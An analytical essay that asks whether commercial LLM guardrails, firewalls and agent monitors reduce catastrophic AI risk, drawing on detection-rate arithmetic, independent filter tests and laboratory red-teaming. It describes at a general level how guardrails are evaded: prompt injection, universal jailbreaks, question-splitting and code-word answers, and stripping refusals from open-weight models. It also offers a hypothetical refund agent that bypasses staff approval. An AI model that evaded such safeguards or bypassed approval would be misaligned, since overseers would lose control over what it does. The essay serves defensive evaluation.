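# Whether enterprise LLM security products bear on catastrophic AI risk

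## What these products do and what counts as catastrophic risk

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns from a large body of text and then writes text in response to what people type. Companies build LLMs into customer-service assistants, coding tools and document search. Vendors sell software that another company, the buyer, installs around its own application to protect it from attacks, data leaks and embarrassment. Their main product is the guardrail, which is software outside the model that checks inputs, outputs or actions and blocks or flags some of them. An AI firewall is a guardrail that sits in the traffic between users, applications and a model. Many vendors also sell monitoring for agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools as well as producing text.

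AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse or malfunction, while AI security is the work of protecting those systems, and the data and tools they can access, from attackers. Scholars disagree about the boundary between the two fields. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both secure systems and loss-of-control risk.

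Some people in AI safety see the vendors' products as useful infrastructure for guarding against misuse and failure. Others see them as ordinary application security, which keeps customer records private but has little relevance to the most capable "frontier" models or to systems that act against their developers' intentions. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the first view some support. It says that safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring strengthen protection against misuse and malfunction, but it describes what AI developers do, so extending the point to outside vendors requires a further argument.

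### One request, step by step

An online retailer might have an assistant that answers questions about orders and can issue refunds. A customer writes that a parcel never came and asks for the money back. The assistant is an agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of an agent: a model that plans and acts, a memory that holds earlier steps, and tools that connect it to the outside world. Some tools only fetch information, such as the order record, while others change something, such as the customer's bank balance.

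*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of a guardrail that Uber's engineers built in-house for customer-facing assistants. The guardrail is itself a language model, and it checks each customer message before the assistant's model receives it. It reads the message alongside a plain-language description of what the assistant should and should not handle, then outputs one word, "allow" or "block". It looks for attacks, and the Uber team that owns an assistant can also set it to block harmless requests outside the assistant's job, such as a request for medical advice from a ride-booking service, while still allowing ordinary ones such as a refund request.

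A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the person it works for. Microsoft makes much the same distinction in its Prompt Shields product, between attacks that users type and attacks that arrive inside documents. Not everyone uses the terms this way. Uber's engineers also call it prompt injection when a user types a command telling the assistant to ignore its instructions.

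When the input check finds a match, the product usually blocks the input. The software company Writer tells its customers that a blocked input never reaches the model, which also saves them the cost of the call. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, has a guardrail that can instead replace personal data with placeholders and let the rest of the message through.

All this happens while the customer waits, so it has to be fast. Uber wanted nine in ten guardrail calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic serve over the internet could not meet that limit consistently, so the engineers ran an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) on Uber's own machines. They compared five candidates and chose the one that let through the largest share of generic attack queries, because the other four turned away more legitimate customers and three of them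 were also too slow. That was a reasonable decision for a company that serves ordinary riders, and it shows that Uber considered turning away legitimate customers worse than missing some attacks.

The model then reads the customer's message together with the retailer's standing instructions and any records the application has fetched. Because of its training, it may still refuse a harmful request that the guardrail missed. In *AI security beyond the model* (2026), the testing firm NSS Labs distinguishes the two protections by the information each can use. A developer trains a model for everybody, whereas a runtime control can take into account who the user is and how sensitive the data are. NSS Labs wrote the paper with F5, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, which all sell into this market and benefit from the argument. The distinction is still sound, because a model cannot learn from training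 which of the retailer's staff may see payroll.

To pay the refund, the model generates a tool call that names the refund tool and supplies an order number and an amount. Microsoft sells a guardrail on its Foundry platform that scans this content before it reaches the tool. If the guardrail finds a match, the call does not run and the agent stops until the user writes again. A second check scans what the tool sends back. If it detects a hidden instruction in the order record, the agent halts and the text stays out of its memory. Both checks are previews and work with only eight kinds of tool. A buyer who switches them on for any other tool gets no protection, and would have to know the list to realise this. Uber's guardrail does not inspect tool calls, and its engineers list inspecting them as future work.

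Scanning text for bad content would miss a refund that isn't owed if the wording were polite. Permissions address this problem. NSS Labs recommends letting the agent take harmless actions freely, requiring confirmation for moderately risky ones, and requiring human approval for sensitive ones, such as changing financial records. The controls should also catch sequences of individually permitted steps that lead to an impermissible result. These limits must hold regardless of the prompt, since an attacker may have written part of it.

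An output check screens the reply before it reaches the customer. Uber uses the same classifier that screens incoming messages to check replies for unsafe content, confidential information, policy breaches and claims to abilities the assistant lacks. *What are AI guardrails?*, an IBM explainer by Krantz and Jonker, describes filters that check a reply sentence by sentence and either block a flagged passage or replace it with a notice. Buyers set the threshold for flagging, and a low one catches more violations but also flags more innocent text. Microsoft's guardrails can instead attach a warning to the model's answer and leave the application to handle it. Improper replies are hard to catch when they contain no forbidden words. For example, a support assistant with access to the customer database can give a true, courteous answer to someone who has no right to it.

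Finally, the system writes a log. Uber's log records the decision, the assistant involved, the policy version and the time taken. Routine records leave out the conversation, and engineers keep only samples of it, which they redact and later delete. NSS Labs, by contrast, says a buyer should be able to reconstruct the whole exchange, from the user's permissions to every tool the agent used, so that it can answer regulators and auditors. Logging less protects privacy but makes investigations harder, and each buyer decides how much to keep.

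### Testing, discovery and monitoring

In attack testing, or red teaming, testers or software that imitates them attack an application before release and record which attacks work. Microsoft offers an automated version that uses more than 20 attack strategies to probe for prompt injection, harmful content, help with misuse and leaks of private data. These products list weaknesses but don't block attacks, so the benefit depends on whether the buyer fixes the weaknesses and tests again when the application changes. At Uber, a new guardrail policy must pass a similar test against a set of known attacks before it goes live.

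Discovery products address AI use by the buyer's own employees. Staff paste contracts and customer lists into chatbots their employer never approved, a practice known as shadow AI. It adds an average of $670,000 to the cost of a data breach, according to Krantz and Jonker, who cite IBM's 2025 report on breaches. *Deep Dive Into The Security for AI Ecosystem* (2024), from the newsletter softwareanalyst, describes a browser extension from the vendor LayerX that monitors employees' use of AI tools and can block a site, raise an alert or stop someone from pasting sensitive data. LayerX sponsors the newsletter, so its praise for the product may be biased, but the description fits the category. These products control where a company's data go and have no effect on how a model behaves.

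Runtime monitoring means watching what an agent does while it works, with the ability to raise an alert or stop it. It covers the steps between input and output, whereas a guardrail like Uber's checks the text at either end. According to the trade news site The Paypers, the vendor Rein Security provides a component that shows security staff each line of code an agent runs and each resource it opens, and blocks harmful actions as they happen. Rein lists the insurer Lemonade and the data company Dun & Bradstreet as customers. In one reported case, an agent that handled onboarding at a large company opened a PDF containing hidden instructions to act outside its role, and Rein's product stopped the action. The account omits the customer's name and what the instructions asked for, so it illustrates how the product works but provides little evidence of how well it works.

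### Who pays, and for whose losses

The usual customer is a company's security department. HiddenLayer's page *AI Guardrails for Safe and Compliant AI* features endorsements mainly from current and former chief information security officers, including those of the National Football League and the software company GitLab. The 2024 overview in softwareanalyst found that AI research teams and data officers also have a growing role in buying decisions, and it put typical contracts between $50,000 and somewhat over $200,000 a year.

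These customers want to avoid losses to their own companies. The threat model in Uber's paper includes responses that could cause "reputational, financial, or legal harm to the organization". HiddenLayer promises to keep personal and proprietary data out of a model's answers and to enforce legal, regulatory and brand requirements, including consistent rules on tone. Harm to people outside the company matters to the buyer as a possible source of lawsuits, fines or bad publicity. The product may protect those people too, but the buyer has little reason to pay for protection against harm that nobody would trace to the company.

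Spending on securing AI is small but growing fast. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, forecasts that it will rise from $2.8 billion in 2026 to almost $4.8 billion in 2027. The total includes more than guardrails. AI application security, the largest named segment, accounts for $508 million in 2026, and close to half of all spending is classed as "other".

### The legal definition of catastrophic risk

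California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, legally defines "catastrophic risk." The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes the act as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

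The definition, which AGORA (2025), an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces in full, has several parts. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must arise from a developer's work with a frontier model or its use of one. The model must threaten to contribute materially to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must come from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of these things:

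- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, harm from lawful federal government activity, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

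The single-incident rule excludes the small leaks that guardrails mostly exist to stop, even if a year's leaks add up to more than $1 billion. Krantz and Jonker put the average cost of a data breach in the United States at $10.22 million, about a hundredth of the act's $1 billion threshold. Property includes intangible property, so an attack that causes no physical damage could still qualify. The act imposes duties on developers of frontier models, but not on a typical vendor or buyer of security products. The legislature also warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, which is a good reason to apply the casualty and damage thresholds to any model, including those the act doesn't cover.

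Some writers reserve the term "catastrophic risk" for human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. The choice of definition affects whether security products bear on catastrophic risk. A product that prevented a billion-dollar cyberattack would have averted a catastrophe under California's definition, but it might have done nothing to reduce the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control.

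### Three routes to catastrophe

Someone could misuse a model by asking it for help building a weapon or attacking a power grid, and by trying to jailbreak it if it refuses. A guardrail could help by recognising the request or the dangerous answer, but only if the person is using an application that has one.

Attackers can also hijack a company's agent. They don't need an account with the company, because the agent can encounter a prompt injection in a web page, document or email during its normal work. Kim and colleagues list cases in which attackers used such weaknesses to access private code repositories and personal bank accounts. How much damage they can do depends on the agent's permissions. The retailer's assistant can give away refunds, while an agent that controls industrial equipment or a payment network could do far worse. Guardrails, permissions and runtime monitors all apply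 to this kind of attack, and much of what vendors sell addresses it directly.

The remaining route, misalignment, involves no attacker. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Suppose the retailer tells its agent to clear a backlog of refund claims by Friday. Staff approval slows the work, so the agent finds a way around it. An input check would not prevent this, because the request was honest. Any protection has to come from limits on the agent's permissions or checks on its actions. Microsoft now lists a control for agents called Task Adherence, which is still in preview.

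## What a filter's detection rate says about rare, severe harm

A guardrail can stop only the dangerous requests and hijacked agents it detects. Vendors measure this by the detection rate, the share of harmful items a filter catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Both are averages over many items, and for most companies an average is good enough. Suppose attackers try 1,000 times a year to trick the retailer's assistant into paying refunds it doesn't owe, and each success costs $1,000. A filter that catches 95% of the attempts cuts the yearly loss from $1 million to $50,000. The retailer has no reason to care which 50 attempts got through, because they all cost the same.

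For catastrophic harm, a filter should be judged by the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once. If someone wants a model's help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, blocking their first 99 requests achieves little if the hundredth works. Their chance of success depends on the filter's detection rate, how often they can try, and what they learn from each failure.

### How repeated tries add up

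Let q be the detection rate and n the number of tries. If the tries are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next, the filter catches all of them with probability q^n. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore:

1 − q^n

If a filter detects 98% of attacks, an attacker has about a 51% chance of getting through at least once in 35 tries, and about an 87% chance in 100. At a detection rate of 99.9%, the attacker needs about 693 tries for a 50% chance, which is still few for someone who can automate them. These figures cover only the filter, and the model behind it may still refuse or give a wrong answer.

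If the company bans an account the first time it catches an attack, each account allows only one failure, so n counts accounts. Someone with one account then has a 2% chance of success, while someone who can open 35 accounts is back at 51%. A more lenient company might ban the user after only some detected attacks. If b is the chance that a detected attack leads to a ban, an attacker who keeps trying with one account succeeds with probability (1 − q) / (1 − q + qb). With q at 98% and b at 10%, that is about 17%.

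Strict bans also hurt honest users. At a hypothetical false-positive rate of 0.5%, a customer who sends 200 harmless messages has a 63% chance of having at least one flagged, by the same formula. A company that banned people at the first alarm would lose many of its regular customers, so it has a strong reason to be lenient. Bans also don't stop prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account.

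Limits on the number of requests reduce n directly. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) tested defences against a standard list of LLM security risks. In three categories, a cap on requests from each network address cut off the attack sessions before the attacks succeeded. An attacker with many addresses would presumably get further.

Slow or uninformative feedback also helps the defender, because attackers improve more slowly when they have to wait for a result or can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Failed attempts give the defender a chance to notice the attack, but only if somebody acts on the logs. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post on the website of the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so a company that watches for failed tool calls could spot them early.

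Real attempts are rarely independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. Sending the same blocked message 100 times is hardly better than sending it once. In the extreme case, a filter always detects 98% of attack methods and never detects the other 2%, so someone who knows only one method has a 2% chance of success however often they repeat it. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, because the detection rate falls as they go. Once a method works, it will often work again, and other people can copy it. The formula is therefore a rough guide to how quickly small gaps add up.

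### Why most alarms about rare events are false

When the harm is rare, false alarms from a low flagging threshold far outnumber real ones. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests, 10 of which are dangerous. A filter with a 95% detection rate catches 9 or 10 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.5%, it also flags about 50,000 harmless requests, so only about one alarm in 5,300 is real. At five minutes per alarm, reading them all would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in a million.

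A buyer may hardly notice this problem. If the filter blocks messages automatically, nobody has to read the alarms, and the drawback is that one harmless message in 200 gets an unhelpful reply. But a determined person can try again after the filter blocks a message. To stop them, someone has to find the ten dangerous requests among the 50,000 alarms.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the quality of the detector while forgetting how rare the event is. Some recent tests take base rates into account. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict misconduct by an AI system before it happens, includes scores for a setting in which 8% of cases are bad. That figure comes from the share of user requests that are malicious, which was the nearest available substitute for the rate of misconduct by models. The 8% rate is 80,000 times the rate in the example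 above.

The choice of monitor matters a great deal. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model acting as a judge caught 95.4% of the runs in which an agent went rogue and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless runs. Rogue runs made up 8.1% of the test, so about 60% of the judge's alerts were right. A guard that relied on fixed patterns flagged 78% of the harmless runs, and only 9% of its alerts were right. The judge would be useful to a company whose agents misbehaved that often. But if only one run in a million went rogue and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about one in 59,000 of its alerts would be right.

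*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows the same effect at less extreme rates. One detector ranked an attacked run above a harmless one about 88% of the time, which is a good score on a common measure. With a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were under attack. When 0.1% of runs were under attack, only 0.4% of its alerts were true. The detector also flagged difficult harmless runs more often than ordinary ones, so a vendor that tests only on easy harmless material will report too few false alerts.

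Some false alarms may still be informative. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a way to estimate how much content breaks a platform's rules. When violations are rare, false positives distort the estimate far more than missed violations do, but expert reviewers typically found that the wrongly flagged items were borderline. If the same were true of dangerous requests, reviewers might learn something from the false alarms, though they would still need a way to decide which of the 50,000 to read first.

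### Vendors' claims and independent tests

Vendors routinely claim that their guardrails detect attacks with 95–98% accuracy or more, according to Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap*. Mindgard competes in the AI security market and would benefit if buyers trusted these claims less. It objects that the figures often come from well-known, obvious attacks, and that buyers who lack expertise ask the vendor how to test the product. This criticism of the testing method is sound. Mindgard also says several of its customers found a large gap between the claimed detection rate and performance against realistic attackers, but it names no vendor and gives no measurements, so estimating the size of the gap requires other evidence. Determined attackers have got past published filters, and Mindgard says it has yet to see one that resists attackers who adapt.

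Accuracy is also a poor measure of a filter because it depends on the mix of items in the test. In the example with 10 million requests, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9999% accurate. Palit and Woods (2025) report a milder case in *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an ordinary chatbot model, sorted 500 prompts, about three-quarters of them malicious. Its accuracy of 84.8% was higher than that of every security product tested, but it wrongly flagged 44% of the harmless prompts.

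Palit and Woods, of the University of Edinburgh, found 13 products but could test only seven, because several vendors did not take part. The best-balanced commercial product, Lakera Guard, caught 50% of the malicious prompts. Adding the instructions of the application that each prompt targeted raised detection to 71%, but it also raised false positives from 5.7% to 14%. The researchers began their search in August 2024, so the results are a poor guide to the vendors' current products, but they show that performance can fall far short of an advertised 95%.

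*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) reports the broadest recent test. None of the three works for a guardrail vendor, and the UK's AI Security Institute gave the project a grant. They compared 33 systems, including dedicated filters and general-purpose models prompted to act as filters. They left out the Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic built to protect its own models, because other companies cannot install those separately. The basic test used 1,100 plainly harmful requests and 300 plainly harmless ones. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3Guard did best, catching 94.9% of the harmful requests in its strict mode and flagging none of the harmless ones.

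Another test, *TRACE* (2026), evaluates 18 guard models on both the prompts that reasoning models receive and the text they produce. PolyGuard-8B, one of the better performers on prompts, missed 9.6% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of the safe ones. The table compares these results.

| Test | Filter | Material | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palit and Woods | Lakera Guard | Attack prompts without context | 50% | 5.7% |
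| Palit and Woods | Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield | Attack prompts without context | 36% | 6.6% |
| Palit and Woods | Calypso AI Moderator | Attack prompts without context | 30% | 8.2% |
| Waibl and colleagues | Qwen3Guard, strict mode | Plain harmful requests | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Waibl and colleagues | Lakera Guard, default setting | Plain harmful requests | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| Waibl and colleagues | Lakera Guard, default setting | Jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% |
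| Waibl and colleagues | Lakera Guard, default setting | Prompt injections | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| Waibl and colleagues | PIGuard | Prompt injections | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| *TRACE* | PolyGuard-8B | Prompts | 90.4% | 9.1% |

Some filters reach the detection rates that vendors advertise. Lakera Guard caught more than 95% of both jailbreaks and prompt injections, but it also flagged 82% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Ordinary customers seldom write that way, and a buyer might be happy to block anyone who does, so the 82% figure overstates how much these false alarms would bother buyers. It still shows that the filter reacted mainly to how a message was written, which is a serious weakness for someone trying to find the few dangerous people among many curious ones.

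The results are better for plain requests about the most dangerous subjects. Waibl and colleagues found that 24 systems caught an average of 90.5% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one of the highest rates among their 11 categories. Qwen3Guard caught all 100 requests in this category. But some security products miss them. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found that two widely used products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of its plain requests about such weapons, while GPT-4 caught all of them. Waibl and colleagues classify both products as detectors of jailbreaks and prompt injections, and tested them only on those. Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that general-purpose models make better filters, but Waibl and colleagues later found dedicated filters equally good at spotting plainly harmful requests.

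A filter's score can vary widely from test to test. Waibl and colleagues found that Google's ShieldGemma-2B caught only 18% of harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones. In *TRACE*, models from the same family instead blocked large amounts of safe content. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten open guard models on published test prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young helped write the new prompts and may have favoured attacks he expected to work, and the small sample gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Neither problem is likely to explain a 57-point gap. The model may have seen the published prompts in training or learned to recognise their style.

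Filters can fail on specialised documents even without a clever attacker. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) describes a trial of eleven prompt-injection guards on legal contracts, which are naturally full of commands. Some guards flagged nearly everything and others almost nothing. None was clearly better than a simple search for suspicious phrases, and the researchers judged none of them usable for screening contracts. A law firm would therefore learn little about its own risk from a guard's score on chatbot messages.

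All these tests are too small to settle the question of rare harm. By the researchers' own estimate, a filter that flags none of 300 harmless requests could still have a false-positive rate of up to 1.3%. At that rate, 10 million harmless requests would produce 130,000 false alarms. To show with reasonable confidence that a filter wrongly flags fewer than one harmless request in a million, a tester would need about three million harmless requests with no false alarms. Waibl and colleagues also left out live traffic, agents and attacks spread over several messages. Their detection rates therefore measure how filters handle a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who keeps adapting would probably get through more often.

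### What a second filter adds

Companies often combine several protections so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose each of two filters misses 2% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 0.04% of attacks get past both. But if the second filter misses half of what the first one misses, 1% get through, which is 25 times as many. Someone making repeated, independent tries has an even chance of getting past a single filter within about 35 tries. Adding the second filter raises that to about 1,730 tries if the misses are independent, but only to about 69 if half of them overlap.

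Tests suggest that filters' misses overlap substantially. Young found that 291 of 1,445 prompts got past at least seven of the ten models. The detection rates he reports imply that only about 140 would have done so if each model's misses had fallen at random among the harmful prompts. Waibl and colleagues found that 17 of 19 systems caught less than half of one type of jailbreak. Adding another filter of the same kind would do little against that attack, even if its average detection rate were excellent. Neither test gives the overlap for a particular pair of products in use, so a buyer would have to measure it.

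A second filter adds false alarms if either filter can block a message, but reduces them if it only rechecks what the first one flags. In the example with 50,000 false alarms, rechecking with an independent filter that has the same error rates would leave about 250, few enough for people to read, and still flag nine of the ten dangerous requests. The real number of false alarms would probably be higher, because harmless messages that fool one filter are likely to fool another.

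Protections that work in different ways, such as a text filter and a limit on an agent's permissions, are less likely to fail together. In *Beyond the Guardrail Trap* (2025), Palo Alto Networks tells buyers that guardrails alone create "a false sense of security" and recommends access controls, human oversight and fewer permissions. The company has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells a platform that includes several of these protections. The official guidance on prompt injection is similar.

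### Official advice on prompt injection

The NCSC post compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field on a website and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by separating the instructions in a query from the data. A language model has no such separation because it receives everything as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so the retailer's instructions and a hidden command in an email reach it in the same form. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, concludes that there is a good chance developers will never fully prevent prompt injection the way they can SQL injection.

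This is a judgement about how current models work, and David C does not claim to have proved that a solution is impossible. The post says filters, special training and ways of marking untrusted text can make attacks harder, but it tells security teams that no product can remove the risk completely. It advises buyers to beware of any vendor that claims to "stop" prompt injection. It also warns specifically about lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways.

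David C therefore recommends limiting what a successful attack could do. An agent reading text from a stranger should have no more power than the company would give that stranger. For example, an assistant should not be able to use sensitive tools while reading email from the public. Ordinary software, rather than a language model, should enforce these limits. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, David C suggests that the system may not be a good use for a language model.

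## Can a company's filter stop someone who wants to cause mass harm?

The NCSC's advice to limit an agent's powers doesn't help against a person who only wants information. Someone planning a biological, chemical or large cyber attack may need only text from a model, such as a laboratory procedure or working attack code. A filter can withhold that text, but only in the application where a company has installed it, and the person can ask elsewhere.

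### Three ways to reach a model

The obvious place for someone to seek help with causing mass harm is a frontier laboratory's own service, such as ChatGPT or Claude. The laboratory trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters the traffic and can close accounts. Anthropic builds its own filters, and a security vendor's product normally plays no part in conversations on a laboratory's own service.

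The person could also go through an application that another company has built on the laboratory's model. That company decides whether to install a guardrail and what it should block. The laboratory's safeguards usually stay in place behind any guardrail, so a dangerous request would have to get past both. According to Natural20's newsletter article *Mythos 5 just got released*, Anthropic supplies developers and cloud marketplaces with Claude Fable 5, the version of its model that carries extra safeguards.

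The last option is to download an open-weight model and run it privately, which leaves the person in charge of every safeguard. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models from many developers, describes how cheap, basic techniques remove a model's trained refusals and how users can disable any separate monitoring model. The developer can't patch weaknesses in a copy it doesn't host. Someone planning an attack wouldn't install a vendor's filter on such a model.

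Privately run models are slightly weaker than the best closed ones. In 2026, UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### How many attempts a company's filter could prevent

A rough estimate multiplies three shares:

reduction = c × d × s

The share of dangerous attempts that filters prevent is c × d × s, where c is the share of attempts that go through an application with a filter, d is the filter's detection rate, and s is the share of blocked people who give up instead of switching to another channel. If c is 5%, d is 95% and s is 10%, filters prevent 0.475% of attempts, or about one in 200. Vendors advertise 95% detection, and the best filters come close to it on some tests, but the 5% and 10% are guesses.

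| Change to the example | c | d | s | Attempts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 95% | 10% | 0.48% |
| The filter is perfect | 5% | 100% | 10% | 0.50% |
| The filter misses half | 5% | 50% | 10% | 0.25% |
| Few attempts go through protected applications | 1% | 95% | 10% | 0.10% |
| Half of attempts go through them | 50% | 95% | 10% | 4.8% |
| Half of blocked people give up | 5% | 95% | 50% | 2.4% |
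| Both of the last two | 50% | 95% | 50% | 24% |

A perfect filter would do only slightly better than the one in the example, even though vendors compete on detection rates. The result depends far more on where dangerous people go for help and what they do after being refused.

The number of companies with guardrails is a poor guide to c. Every retailer in the country could protect its refund assistant without raising c much, because someone who wants to make a nerve agent has little reason to ask one. An employee might ask the general-purpose assistant at work, but the employer knows the names of the people using that system. An AI laboratory could estimate part of c by counting how many of the dangerous requests it detects arrive through its customers' applications.

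The least known input is s, because the company has no record of whether a person who leaves after a refusal gave up or asked elsewhere. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others. This claim isn't based on measurement, but it is a sensible expectation for anyone determined enough to carry out an attack. Those who give up are probably the least committed, so a filter may prevent a smaller share of harm than of attempts.

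The formula also counts requests that the laboratory would have stopped without the company's filter. If the laboratory's safeguards would catch 90% of the same requests, and the two systems miss requests independently, the filter's own contribution falls from 0.475% to about 0.05%.

However, switching models can lower an attacker's chance of success. If everyone who switches ends up with a model that halves their chance, the filters in the example would reduce successful attacks by about 2.6%, even though nine in ten blocked people kept trying. This effect makes laboratories' filters much more useful than their customers' filters. Someone blocked by a company's filter can ask the same model through the laboratory's own service, whereas someone blocked by the laboratory with the best model has to use a worse one.

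The UK AISI report makes a related case for strong safeguards on the most capable models. Safeguards won't prevent all misuse, because developing a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. But they can delay the wide availability of a dangerous capability, and governments and defenders can use this "adaptation buffer" to prepare. A filter on one company's application doesn't create that delay while the same model remains available elsewhere.

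### How Anthropic builds and tests its own filters

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic puts around its models to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company built the first version. Staff wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should permit and block. It allows explaining high-school chemistry, for instance, but not helping someone purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote questions and answers for each category. The researchers translated and reworded these, disguised them with known jailbreaks, and added harmless material so that the filter would learn to distinguish what to permit from what to block.

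They used the results to train two classifiers. One reads the user's input. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after each word or part of a word, whether the whole answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the answer stops there.

The researchers worried most about universal jailbreaks, methods that work on the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. As earlier calculations showed, repeated tries favour an attacker who needs only one success. But making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice may need a correct answer at every one. In a simple model by Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a process is about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes the defender's advantage because the same method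 works at each step.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype filter and offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons. They submitted 113 reports, but none included answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

The prototype was too strict for real use because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the model alone blocked 14%. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. But the human testers had not attacked this version, so their thousands of hours of work are weak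 evidence of how well it would resist people.

Later testing found two ways around that design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Some attackers scattered pieces of a dangerous question through harmless text. Others had the model answer in code words that looked innocent without the question. Two attacks that combined these methods also made the model's answers worse, cutting Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive poor advice, though the gap between the two scores suggests that better attacks exist.

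Anthropic responded with a filter that reads the answer together with the question. To save money, the newest system first runs a check that takes very little compute, called a probe, on the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. Only suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to a second classifier. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them helped more than combining two classifiers that both read text.

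A vendor whose product filters the traffic between a company and an AI lab can't copy this design, because the vendor can read the text but not the model's internal numbers. It could use the design with an open-weight model running on the buyer's own machines.

The new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, which would be about 5,000 of the 10 million requests in the earlier example. In roughly 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. At the earlier system's rate, they would have found one or two serious weaknesses in the same number of attempts, so the count is too small to show that the new system is harder to break than the earlier one.

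Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier system, using automated tools and substantial effort, although the programme itself had found none. A buyer should therefore be cautious when a vendor says nobody has claimed its prize.

### How long it takes experts to defeat laboratory safeguards

Government testers have had more success than participants in Anthropic's bug bounty program. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, but finding them has become harder. It tested safeguards against biological misuse on two models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to break the first with a publicly known attack, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

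Protection varies by subject and by company. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, whose team at AISI carries out these attacks, said that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. The newest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break. He attributed improvements in protection mainly to the money and effort companies had put into safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break. His team's attacks also improve whenever defences do.

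Results from 2026 fit this pattern. UK AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the testers from checking the final version. In February, the institute also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

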